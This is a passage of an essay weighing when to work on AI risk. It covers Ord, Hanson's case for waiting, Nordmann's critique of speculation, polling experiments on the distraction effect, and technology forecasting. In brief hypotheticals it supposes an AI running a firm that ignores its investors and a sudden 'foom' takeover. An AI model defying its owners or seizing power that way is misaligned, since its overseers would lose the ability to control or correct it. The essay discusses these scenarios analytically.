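Ord's first essay also appeared in 2014 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature there, chose the essay and asked in a comment whether the movement should have put more into growing its community over the previous decade and less into research. The few people who explained their answers under the essay leaned towards yes. One thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that large problems demand, and that other work had repeatedly drawn people away from successful recruiting projects, but hesitated to be very confident because the decade had also been "a pretty marked success". Another answered mainly on the basis of a belief that people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

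A few volunteers on a forum cannot settle the matter, and the growth of the field is consistent with both views. Ord's defenders can argue that recruiting people and raising money worked, and that doing more of both would have worked better. His critics can argue that the field grew because researchers had already produced something worth joining, as Ord's reader predicted in 2014.

The answer also depends on a date nobody knows yet. Ord's median of 2038 is close to the 2040 in the survey he used in 2014, although the two are for different thresholds. If 2038 is about right, there was time for the decade he set aside for groundwork, and about twelve years remain for the specific research he wanted to come afterwards. If Kokotajlo's 2030 is closer, three-quarters of the time available in 2014 has already gone, and people will have to rush some of the research Ord advised them to postpone.

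## The case for waiting until the technology takes shape

The economist Robin Hanson thought that nearly all work on AI risk should wait, including much of the groundwork that Ord wanted people to do early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepts that AI will be a large part of the world when it arrives and will then deserve a fair amount of effort. He objects to starting before anyone knows how the systems will work or how the economy will use them. He restated the argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). It has five premises:

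1. People will understand the problem better later, so the same effort will achieve more. This is Ord's nearsightedness.
2. Money invested now will pay for more analysis later.
3. Useful safety work needs a concrete design to examine.
4. Problems will show themselves while there is still time to fix them.
5. AI will improve in many small steps, not a few large jumps.

Waiting could be efficient and still end in disaster, so the case depends heavily on the last two premises.

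### AI as an ordinary technology

Hanson starts by assuming that AI will resemble earlier broad technologies such as energy and transport. With those technologies, many suppliers compete at similar prices, products improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. An AI that takes over a person's job can mostly do the same kinds of harm the person could have done. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm and ignored its investors would be more dangerous, but human managers sometimes ignore investors too, and owners usually have ways to stop them. Hanson thinks liability insurance can cover most of the damage to bystanders.

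The comparison works well for a taxi firm but less well for an AI that runs an army, which Hanson also discusses, because no insurer could pay for the loss of a country. The argument therefore assumes that no single failure will be enormous.

The benefit of saving money depends on how long the wait is. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century but only $2.7 million in twenty years. A long wait also requires a healthy economy, because it would be hard to earn 5% a year in a shrinking one. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson expects the world's population to peak in roughly thirty years and innovation then to slow to a stop, perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives first.

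Hanson's third premise draws on engineering practice. The designers of a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst, if a particular strut broke, or if both failed at once. They prepare for many accidents that never occur, but they work from a plan of the plant. He thinks people almost never anticipate failures successfully from an abstract description of a system.

### Preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000

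Hanson asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They might have grasped that two rivals can both be better off if neither builds a certain weapon, but he doubts they could have done anything useful with the idea. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a critical reply, quotes a later version of the thought experiment in which people in 1500 try to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons.

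Hanson uses the example mainly to answer people who want to build a research field early. He says people should start building a field only when the time left before it is needed roughly matches the time it takes to build. If the need is ten times further away than that, he thinks starting now is "crazy".

Hanson did not want the number of researchers to fall to zero, because someone has to keep asking whether the time has come. He thought a dozen might be enough and a hundred probably would be, far fewer than the 1,100 who worked in the field by 2025. He was more concerned about how many people interested in the future thought about little besides AI risk. He wanted a book with twenty chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI risk. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that he could not think what the other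 nineteen would be, because he expected AI to dominate any future in which technology kept advancing.

The thought experiment shows convincingly that preparation can start too early. It does not show that 2019 was too early, because that depends on whether people then were as ignorant of advanced AI as people in the year 1000 were of nuclear weapons. Researchers in 2019 already had working neural networks to study, while nobody in the year 1000 had even a small nuclear reactor to study.

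### Why the argument depends on lumpiness

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He used the idea to explain his long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research. Yudkowsky feared what he called "foom", in which one AI system suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson agrees that this would justify starting immediately, since people could influence the system only before the jump and would not know when it was coming.

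In Hanson's example, human-level AI arrives in a single jump that is equally likely in any year, and the average wait is 200 years. The chance that it comes next year is then 1 in 200, or 0.5%, which he says is high enough to justify doing something. If progress is instead made up of many small steps, the total time might be 10% shorter or longer than expected, and arrival next year is practically impossible.

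In a simple model, the danger of AI arriving surprisingly early shrinks quickly as the number of required steps grows. If AI needs k steps, one after another, and each takes a random time averaging 200/k years, the average total is always 200 years. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual date is likely to fall from that average, is 200/√k years.

| Steps needed | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
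|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

Assuming a hundred steps gives Hanson's figure of about 10% either way. But even with four steps, arrival within twenty years is very unlikely, so his argument does not require perfectly smooth progress.

However, the table assumes that people know how far away AI is. Suppose progress is completely smooth, but there is a 10% chance that AI is 20 years away and a 90% chance that it is 220 years away. The average is still 200 years, yet the chance that AI arrives within 20 years is 10%, slightly more than with a single jump. Progress in small steps rules out an early surprise only if people can tell roughly how many steps remain.

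Hanson recognises this problem. He says that people with no idea how close they were would still reach the threshold at a fairly random time. He answers that experienced AI researchers did have an idea, and agreed that AI was not close. The case for waiting therefore relies on an estimate of how far off AI is, as well as on the history of innovation.

### Citations, locomotives and brains

Hanson's main measure of lumpiness is how often researchers cite each other's papers. If a few breakthroughs produced most of the progress in a field, he would expect a few papers to receive most of the citations. But the most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total, and the pattern is much the same in every field. He also cites a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps in speed and efficiency are a small part of the overall improvement.

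He offers two reasons for this pattern. A big idea usually needs many smaller ones to make it work, which spreads out its effect. Jumps in narrow technologies also average out across a broad category, and "mental tasks" is an even broader category than energy or transport. Hanson recalls an analysis that found AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, to be on trend given the computing power it used, although it had looked like a sudden leap.

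Byrnes thinks the citation figures are weak evidence about sudden arrivals. The Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, had been open for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, so the progress looks gradual in hindsight, but beforehand nobody knew whether those ideas would lead to a proof or how many steps were left. Similarly, many people did not believe the Wright brothers had flown even after public demonstrations.

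Hanson himself says that mathematics is no lumpier than other fields by this measure, and allows that fields may differ "in some more fundamental sense". A measure that gives the same result for every field is poor evidence about whether AI is unusual. The locomotive record is better evidence because it tracks what the machines could do.

Human evolution is an awkward case for both sides. Hanson accepts the common account that human brains have much the same structure as chimpanzee brains. Modest improvements in observing, imitating and speaking allowed humans to accumulate knowledge over generations. He takes this as evidence against a single secret ingredient of intelligence. But on this account, small improvements also had enormous consequences once they passed a threshold. Byrnes worries that AI might cross a similar threshold, with one version of a program gaining little from the world's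 books, software and computers and the next able to use them fully.

Hanson says he could be persuaded by an experiment in which researchers build systems with different basic designs, put different amounts of work into each and compare the results. If a better design typically improved performance by 10%, he would keep his view, but an improvement by a factor of 10 or 100 would make a sudden lead plausible.

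So far, competition among AI companies looks much as he expected. In 2022 he observed that machine-learning systems were similar in ability and improving gradually, and in late 2026 several companies' leading models are still broadly similar in ability. He was less accurate about specialisation, describing a future in which AI systems are about as specialised as human workers, whereas a single model can now write software, draft contracts and prove theorems.

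Hanson distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal that AI is safer when separate firms supply many narrow services, none broad enough to take over the world. General-purpose models weaken that protection even if no company makes a sudden leap.

### Whether useful work can start before the designs exist

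Byrnes agreed with Hanson that there would be much more safety work to do once people were building advanced AI, but disagreed that there was little to do in 2019. His examples included specifying exactly what it means for an AI to have a limited task, and working out how to make AI safe if companies built it with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding success. He thought these problems would not become much easier just because AI had advanced.

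Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, argued to Hanson that if advanced AI resembled existing neural networks, researchers could already study how to understand these networks' inner workings and how to train them against inputs designed to make them fail. Hanson did not object to that work if the assumption was true. He doubted only that neural network techniques would lead to broad human-level AI within twenty years.

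His third premise was good advice in 2014, when much safety research addressed a different kind of system. But companies kept building on neural networks, so by 2019 researchers had something reasonably concrete to study.

### Warnings that come too late

In his 2022 essay, Hanson is puzzled that many experts reject Yudkowsky's sudden scenario yet still consider AI risk an urgent priority. He compares AI to cars. Because each car crash is small and local, people could wait for crashes to happen and then make cars safer. He doubts that many problems require coordination before anyone has seen an example of them.

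Byrnes explains how gradual progress could still be too fast. If advanced AI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, people will have unsafe AI for five years. He imagines accidents getting worse over a decade or two. Each time, researchers propose fixes that either fail or make the AI less useful. Some countries regulate, while others hope that a more capable system will solve the problem. Everyone has plenty of warning, but engineers can see a fault repeatedly and still not know how to repair it.

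He also thinks some decisions come long before any accident. If researchers show that one approach to AI is dangerous while it is still decades from working, the world might agree to pursue another. Such an agreement becomes far harder to reach once anyone can download a working program.

A field also takes time to grow. If Hanson's core of a hundred researchers expanded by 35% a year after a clear warning, it would have about 450 people after five years and 2,000 after ten. That is roughly the rate at which the technical field may have grown after 2015. Many of the researchers would be beginners, and nobody knows whether either number would be enough, but ten years of warning would be far more useful than five.

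Hanson's own forecasts suggest that the time could be short. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson explains that a typical factory takes only a few months to produce as much value as it cost to build, but factories cannot make the workers they need. If they could make human-level AI, the whole economy could grow that fast. He considers a decade plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI. That may be right, but governments would also need to agree on a response within that decade.

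He does suggest a safeguard: a tracking system that would show when to start building the field. Experts could list the difficulties AI must overcome and record which ones it can handle. He also points to a US government database in which people have rated the automation of about 800 kinds of job over twenty years. In 2019 he saw little change in which jobs were automated, and almost no effect on wages or employment.

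The list of difficulties is the more promising idea. The jobs data mostly reflect automation unrelated to AI research, and businesses often adopt a technology years after it becomes possible. Hanson concedes that such data would help people prepare for effects already arriving, but not decide whether to start early. He also fears that alarms raised too soon will make people ignore later ones, so he would want strong evidence before raising one.

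### The estimate of a century

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Bergal (2019) traced much of Hanson's disagreement with other people concerned about AI risk to this estimate.

He had personal reasons for caution. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he was so impressed by demonstrations of AI that he left his course and spent nine years in AI research. He later concluded that equally impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He also distrusted surveys in which researchers said AI was 40 or 50 years away, because researchers gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years, since they knew its obstacles in detail.

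Hanson based the estimate on his view that minds are clever mainly because they contain a great many specialised tools, and that no easy learning method would find them all. He pointed out that machines had long had more computing power than a cockroach, yet none could do everything a cockroach does. He may be right that intelligence is a large collection of small tools. But training a neural network can produce many of these tools at once, without engineers having to invent each one, so intelligence can be complicated without taking centuries to build.

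When the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. In a 2023 interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff would end the world at less than 1%. He may have changed his timeline since then. In 2026 a reader of his blog thought two recent posts showed a change of mind and asked him to explain it.

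The estimate of a century now looks very doubtful. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI progress over the previous 18 months was faster than even experts had expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo, who expects AI far beyond human ability in 2027, and the more cautious Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's date is 110 years earlier than Hanson's median for human-level AI.

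Even if Hanson was wrong about how far away the technology was, his reasoning about when to start may still be right. Waiting is sensible when nobody can yet see the shape of a problem, provided that people will have enough time once they can. His rule for building a field compares the time required with the time remaining. The AI safety field took about ten years to build. If Hanson's date of 2150 was right, 2019 was far too early to start, because 131 years remained, about thirteen times as long as the field took to build. If Erdil's date of 2040 was right, only 21 years remained, about twice as long as the field took, so by Hanson's rule 2019 was a reasonable time to be building it.

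## The case that speculation takes attention from present problems

Hanson wanted most work on AI risk to wait because it would achieve more later. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected instead that early discussion uses up attention that existing technologies need. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to bring mind-reading implants, general abundance and even immortality, and ethicists had begun to debate these prospects. Critics of AI forecasts have since made much the same complaint.

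### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann uses the term "foreshortening the conditional" for a pattern in these debates. A writer begins a sentence with something that might become possible and ends it with a consequence that people must deal with now, no longer treating the technology as doubtful.

One of his examples is about research on ageing. He gives an innocent version of the claim and a foreshortened one, and the steps between them are roughly these:

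1. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann accepts this as true and perfectly legitimate.
2. The writer drops the "ever" and assumes that research will deliver the treatment within a relevant period.
3. The writer also answers the open question: withholding the treatment would be like murder.
4. Anyone who doubts the research today is therefore complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support it.

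The argument includes no evidence that ageing can be conquered. Its call for action depends entirely on how terrible it would be to withhold a treatment that does not exist.

Writers can also drop the "if" by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

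That date depends on what "a similar rate" means. Patients would have reached 150 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, by about 2013 if the speed had kept multiplying by twenty every four years, but they would have needed more than seven centuries if it had kept rising by 38 bits every four years.

Nordmann contrasted such speculation with the response to global warming. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it. He wanted people who forecast radical technologies to accept the same burden of proof. He accepted that philosophers can use imaginary cases, such as immortality, to ask what people want from life, provided that nobody mistakes these cases for forecasts.

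### The price of an irrelevant concern

Nordmann calls ethical concern a "scarce and valuable resource" that speculation wastes. While ethicists discussed machines that might read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, which sends signals into the brain through implanted electrodes. It relieves tremors and severe depression, but it can also change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. Nordmann thought it deserved the attention that the mind-reading machines were getting.

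*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) challenged the best-known defence of speculation. The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that advanced nanotechnology would be disruptive enough to merit consideration even if it was a remote possibility. They suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. This seems prudent, since an irrelevant concern would waste only a few papers.

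Nordmann and Arie Rip, a researcher in technology policy, replied that this leaves out the issues ethicists neglect when they spend their time on speculation. For example, remote monitoring was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals, but ethicists had paid it relatively little attention.

They also thought that ethicists lend credibility to a prediction by debating its consequences, and that this is why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate. They wanted ethicists to ask which promises were plausible enough to deserve reflection, and to study particular products instead of "nanotechnology" in general. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting that Nordmann attended, lists other proposals of his, including that a committee of historians and statisticians should assess Kurzweil's thesis of exponential growth.

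Nordmann and Rip mention at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology, but they don't say how many were speculative. It is therefore hard to tell whether speculation was crowding out other work or was just more noticeable.

### How Nordmann's examples turned out

Anyone who dismisses a technology as too remote to discuss is also making a long-range forecast. Nordmann's examples are now nearly twenty years old, so they are a small test of his judgement.

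He was right to doubt two of them, since nobody has conquered ageing or built the molecular factories that were supposed to produce global abundance.

Brain implants are harder to judge. They did not reach the speed of speech by 2020, but in 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation. These devices pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth, so they do not read thoughts in the sense Nordmann ridiculed. Still, Colorado's legislators considered the privacy of brain data pressing enough to protect by law in 2024.

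Nordmann's criticism has held up worst on AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it meant equal odds, and said the prospect "remains incredible". Bostrom's sentence now looks cautious, since Ord, Kokotajlo and Erdil each give a median date of 2040 or earlier for some form of very advanced AI.

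A rule against discussing incredible futures would therefore have saved ethicists some wasted effort on immortality and abundance, but it would also have stopped them from discussing human-level AI. Four examples are too few to measure how often Nordmann was right, but they suggest that it is as hard to predict which futures can be ignored as which ones need preparation.

### Weighing speculation or examining it

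The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether an issue is speculative is beside the point. She thought ethicists should do whatever is most valuable, which need not mean concentrating on current issues or the most likely future ones. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports preparing for even a very unlikely outcome if it would be severe enough. She also thought that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

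Roache's reply is convincing against a general rule, but applying her test requires numbers. In the earlier example, preparation that would avert 1% of a $100 billion loss with a 1% chance of happening is worth $10 million. It should take priority over work on a present harm that would save $5 million, but not over work that would save $20 million. If the chance of the loss were 3%, the preparation would be worth $30 million and should take priority over both. For most early technologies, nobody knows the probability even to within a factor of three. The philosopher Eline de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, doubts that "risk" is the right word when the probabilities are unknown, but accepts that a potentially vast impact might justify serious attention to improbable scenarios.

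Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He thinks speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, as long as people examine its assumptions about the future. He calls such work explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, because it cannot tell anyone what to do about a particular device.

*Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) describes vision assessment, a method that treats a vision of the future as evidence about the people who hold it. The assessor asks who is promoting the vision, whose interests it serves, and whether its technical and moral assumptions are plausible. For the claim that molecular factories will bring global abundance, an assessor might ask whether such machines are feasible, whether energy and raw materials would be cheap enough, and why the owners would share the output. The last question is worth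 asking today even if nobody ever builds the machines.

Urueña argues that Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to people who try to predict the future, and that exploring several alternative futures or questioning existing visions avoids most of the problem. De Jong proposes that ethicists study the hopes and meanings people attach to a technology while it is new, and assess its detailed consequences once its uses are clearer.

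*From Nano to Quantum* (Shelley-Egan and De Jong, 2025) points out that even Nordmann and Rip accepted that ethics involves some speculation. Grunwald's approach therefore settles much of the dispute about method. It is less useful to a government that has examined a vision and found it plausible, but still has to decide how much to spend on it. Examining visions also takes up time that ethicists could spend on present problems.

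### From overpopulation on Mars to doomsday headlines

The best-known version of the complaint about AI comes from Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu. He told an interviewer that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the full remark, given in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that a Martian colony might well be overcrowded in hundreds of years, but that nobody could work on the problem productively yet. He considered the loss of jobs to machines a bigger worry.

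He used a shorter version at a conference the following year, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that he later added that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job displacement.

Ng's Mars comparison is about timing, so it is closer to Hanson's argument than to Nordmann's. Ng claims that one worry distracts from another only in his later remark. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse. Language models can now translate fluently, partly because they were trained on far more text. Mass unemployment caused by AI was also a forecast when Ng called it the serious issue, so a strict ban on speculation would have ruled out his own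 concern.

The dispute became much louder in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about the dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Nordmann and Rip had said something similar about the promoters of nanotechnology. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that people can discuss both present and future dangers.

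In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accused *Nature* of overlooking a basic safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, which is 500,000 times Price's limit.

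The 5% is a guess about an unprecedented event, and nobody has shown that the people surveyed are good at such guesses. But even if it is a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above the limit. Price's rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it does not establish how much attention the danger should get, or whether that attention leaves less for present harms.

### What 10,800 people said after reading the news

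Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on public opinion. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024:

- Study 1, in February, with 3,000 people in the United States
- Study 2, in May, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom
- Study 3, in June, with 4,800 people in the United States

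The researchers assigned three groups of participants to read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

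The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
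| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
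| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, while their concern about immediate harm mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. The distraction theory predicts such a fall, and this one narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in the same rating, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

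Some readers have overstated these results. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once. By 2024 all four groups, including the control group, had lived through a year of doomsday coverage, so comparing them would not reveal any distraction that coverage had already caused. People can also rate every danger on a list highly, so their ratings don't measure how dangers compete for a parliament's limited time.

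Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigners' messages about existential risk have not kept the public engaged, and that concern rises when people hear about closer problems such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If so, talk of extinction is unlikely to make the public forget present harms.

### Lawmakers, funders and researchers

The evidence is mixed on whether speculation distracts lawmakers from present problems. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, after months of warnings about extinction. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The same year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

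The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days after the order, fits the distraction theory better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms, which is reasonable if those bodies do the work. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites an opposing argument from the House of Lords, which warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

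Organisations working on present harms continued to receive grants after the warnings about extinction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings. Interest in all aspects of AI was also growing after the release of ChatGPT. Funding for work on present harms could therefore have risen even if the warnings drew some money away from it.

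Nordmann's argument should apply most directly to researchers' time. Ng said in 2017 that talent was the scarcest resource in AI. A year spent on extinction risk takes a year of work away from present harms only if the researcher would otherwise have studied a problem such as discrimination, rather than, say, designed advertising systems.

Nordmann was criticising people who already worked on the ethics of nanotechnology, so a paper on mind-reading probably replaced one on a topic such as deep-brain stimulation. AI safety has grown partly by attracting money and people from outside AI ethics, and to that extent it has taken less from work on present harms than his argument implies.

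## Why the date of a technological change is so hard to foresee

The choice between starting early, waiting and concentrating on present problems depends partly on how far away a technology is. Hanson never doubted that AI would become a large part of the world, and much of his disagreement with people who worried about it was about when this would happen. *Futurism's Track Record* gives Muehlhauser's impressions after he tracked down many old predictions and read histories of invention. He thinks futurists have judged fairly well what would become possible, while educated opinion has almost always underestimated it. But he thinks futurists often set the date too early and showed little ability to foresee a technology's long-term social effects or which working inventions people would buy.

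Studies of old forecasts support most of this. The forecasters in Mullins's collection were better at predicting what would happen than when, and Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right more often about machines than about society.

It is harder to show that dates are usually too early. Until a technology arrives, a predicted date can prove too early but not too late. People who consider something impossible or centuries away also seldom publish a date, so the record contains few of their mistakes. One of Muehlhauser's readers thought the worst failures were the things futurists did not predict at all, such as home computers. Another replied that a 1946 science fiction story had described networked home computers.

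The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who calculated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide would warm the planet, fits only part of Muehlhauser's description. He was right that burning coal could change the climate. But MIRI's *how effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) recounts that he did not foresee how quickly emissions would rise, and that he expected the warming to benefit people. He misjudged the social effects, as Muehlhauser would expect, but he expected the change later than it came.

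### Missing parts, reluctant buyers and trends that stop

A new machine usually needs several things to work at once, so it has to wait for the slowest of them. Suppose a device depends on three inventions, and a forecaster correctly expects each to take ten years on average. It is tempting to say that the device is ten years away. But if the inventions arrive independently, each with the same chance in every year, the average wait for the last one is

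10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 18 years

The chance of having all three parts within ten years is only about 25%. A forecaster with accurate estimates for each part can therefore predict a date for the whole that is much too early.

Forecasters may also not know that a technology still lacks a necessary part. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said it was still possible that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser (2016) points out that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. AI researchers in 2015 had that speed and plenty of memory but still could not build such an intelligence, so they must have lacked something else.

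Even when a technology works, people may not want it. A reader of Muehlhauser's post gives the example of airships, which writers expected to capture cities and sink navies. They turned out to be fragile, slow and dangerous because of details such as wind drag and frame strength. The reader thinks nuclear-powered merchant ships and supersonic airliners disappointed for similar reasons.

Cost can delay a technology for decades after its first demonstration. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare nuclear and solar power, which both emerged in the 1950s. A solar module cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Solar cells worked on a satellite in 1958, but they took half a century to become cheap enough for ordinary power stations. The cost of American nuclear power rose two- or threefold instead, and for several decades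 experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three.

Trends can also level off. Passenger aircraft became much faster until jets arrived in the 1950s, but today's airliners cruise at roughly the same speed as those early jets. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from the 1970s until 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise to replace ordinary jets. Someone who extended the trend in 1960 would have correctly predicted that engineers could build supersonic airliners, but would have wrongly expected most people to fly on them.

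### Twenty doublings

Forecasters can also get the date badly wrong if they foresee a steady trend but slightly misjudge its speed. Suppose a technology will become useful once computers are a million times as powerful as today's. That takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to a millionfold improvement | Improvement after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
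| 12 months | 100% | 20 | 1,000,000 times |
| 18 months | 59% | 30 | 10,000 times |
| 24 months | 41% | 40 | 1,000 times |

People use "Moore's law" to mean both the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years and the doubling of computing speed every 18 months. That six-month difference in doubling time can move a predicted date by ten years, so two forecasters who both rely on Moore's law could disagree without noticing why.

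An error about how much improvement the technology needs can shift the forecast date by less. If the technology needs ten million times the power instead of a million times, that adds only 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each.

### How quickly a trend forecast becomes uncertain

Farmer and Lafond worked out how much to trust a forecast that simply extends a trend. They start from the logarithm of a technology's cost, because a steady percentage fall then appears as a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount, μ, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they take the average change over the past m years and assume that it will continue. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

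(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets is there because shocks accumulate. After a bad year, later years start from a higher cost. The τ²/m allows for error in estimating the trend. Doubling the forecast period doubles the error caused by a small mistake in the yearly rate, and so quadruples the squared error, but more years of past data make the mistake smaller. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K from limited data.

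With only five years of data, the typical error of a forecast twenty years ahead is about nine times that of a forecast one year ahead. With 33 years of data, the typical error at twenty years is about 57% of what it is with five years of data.

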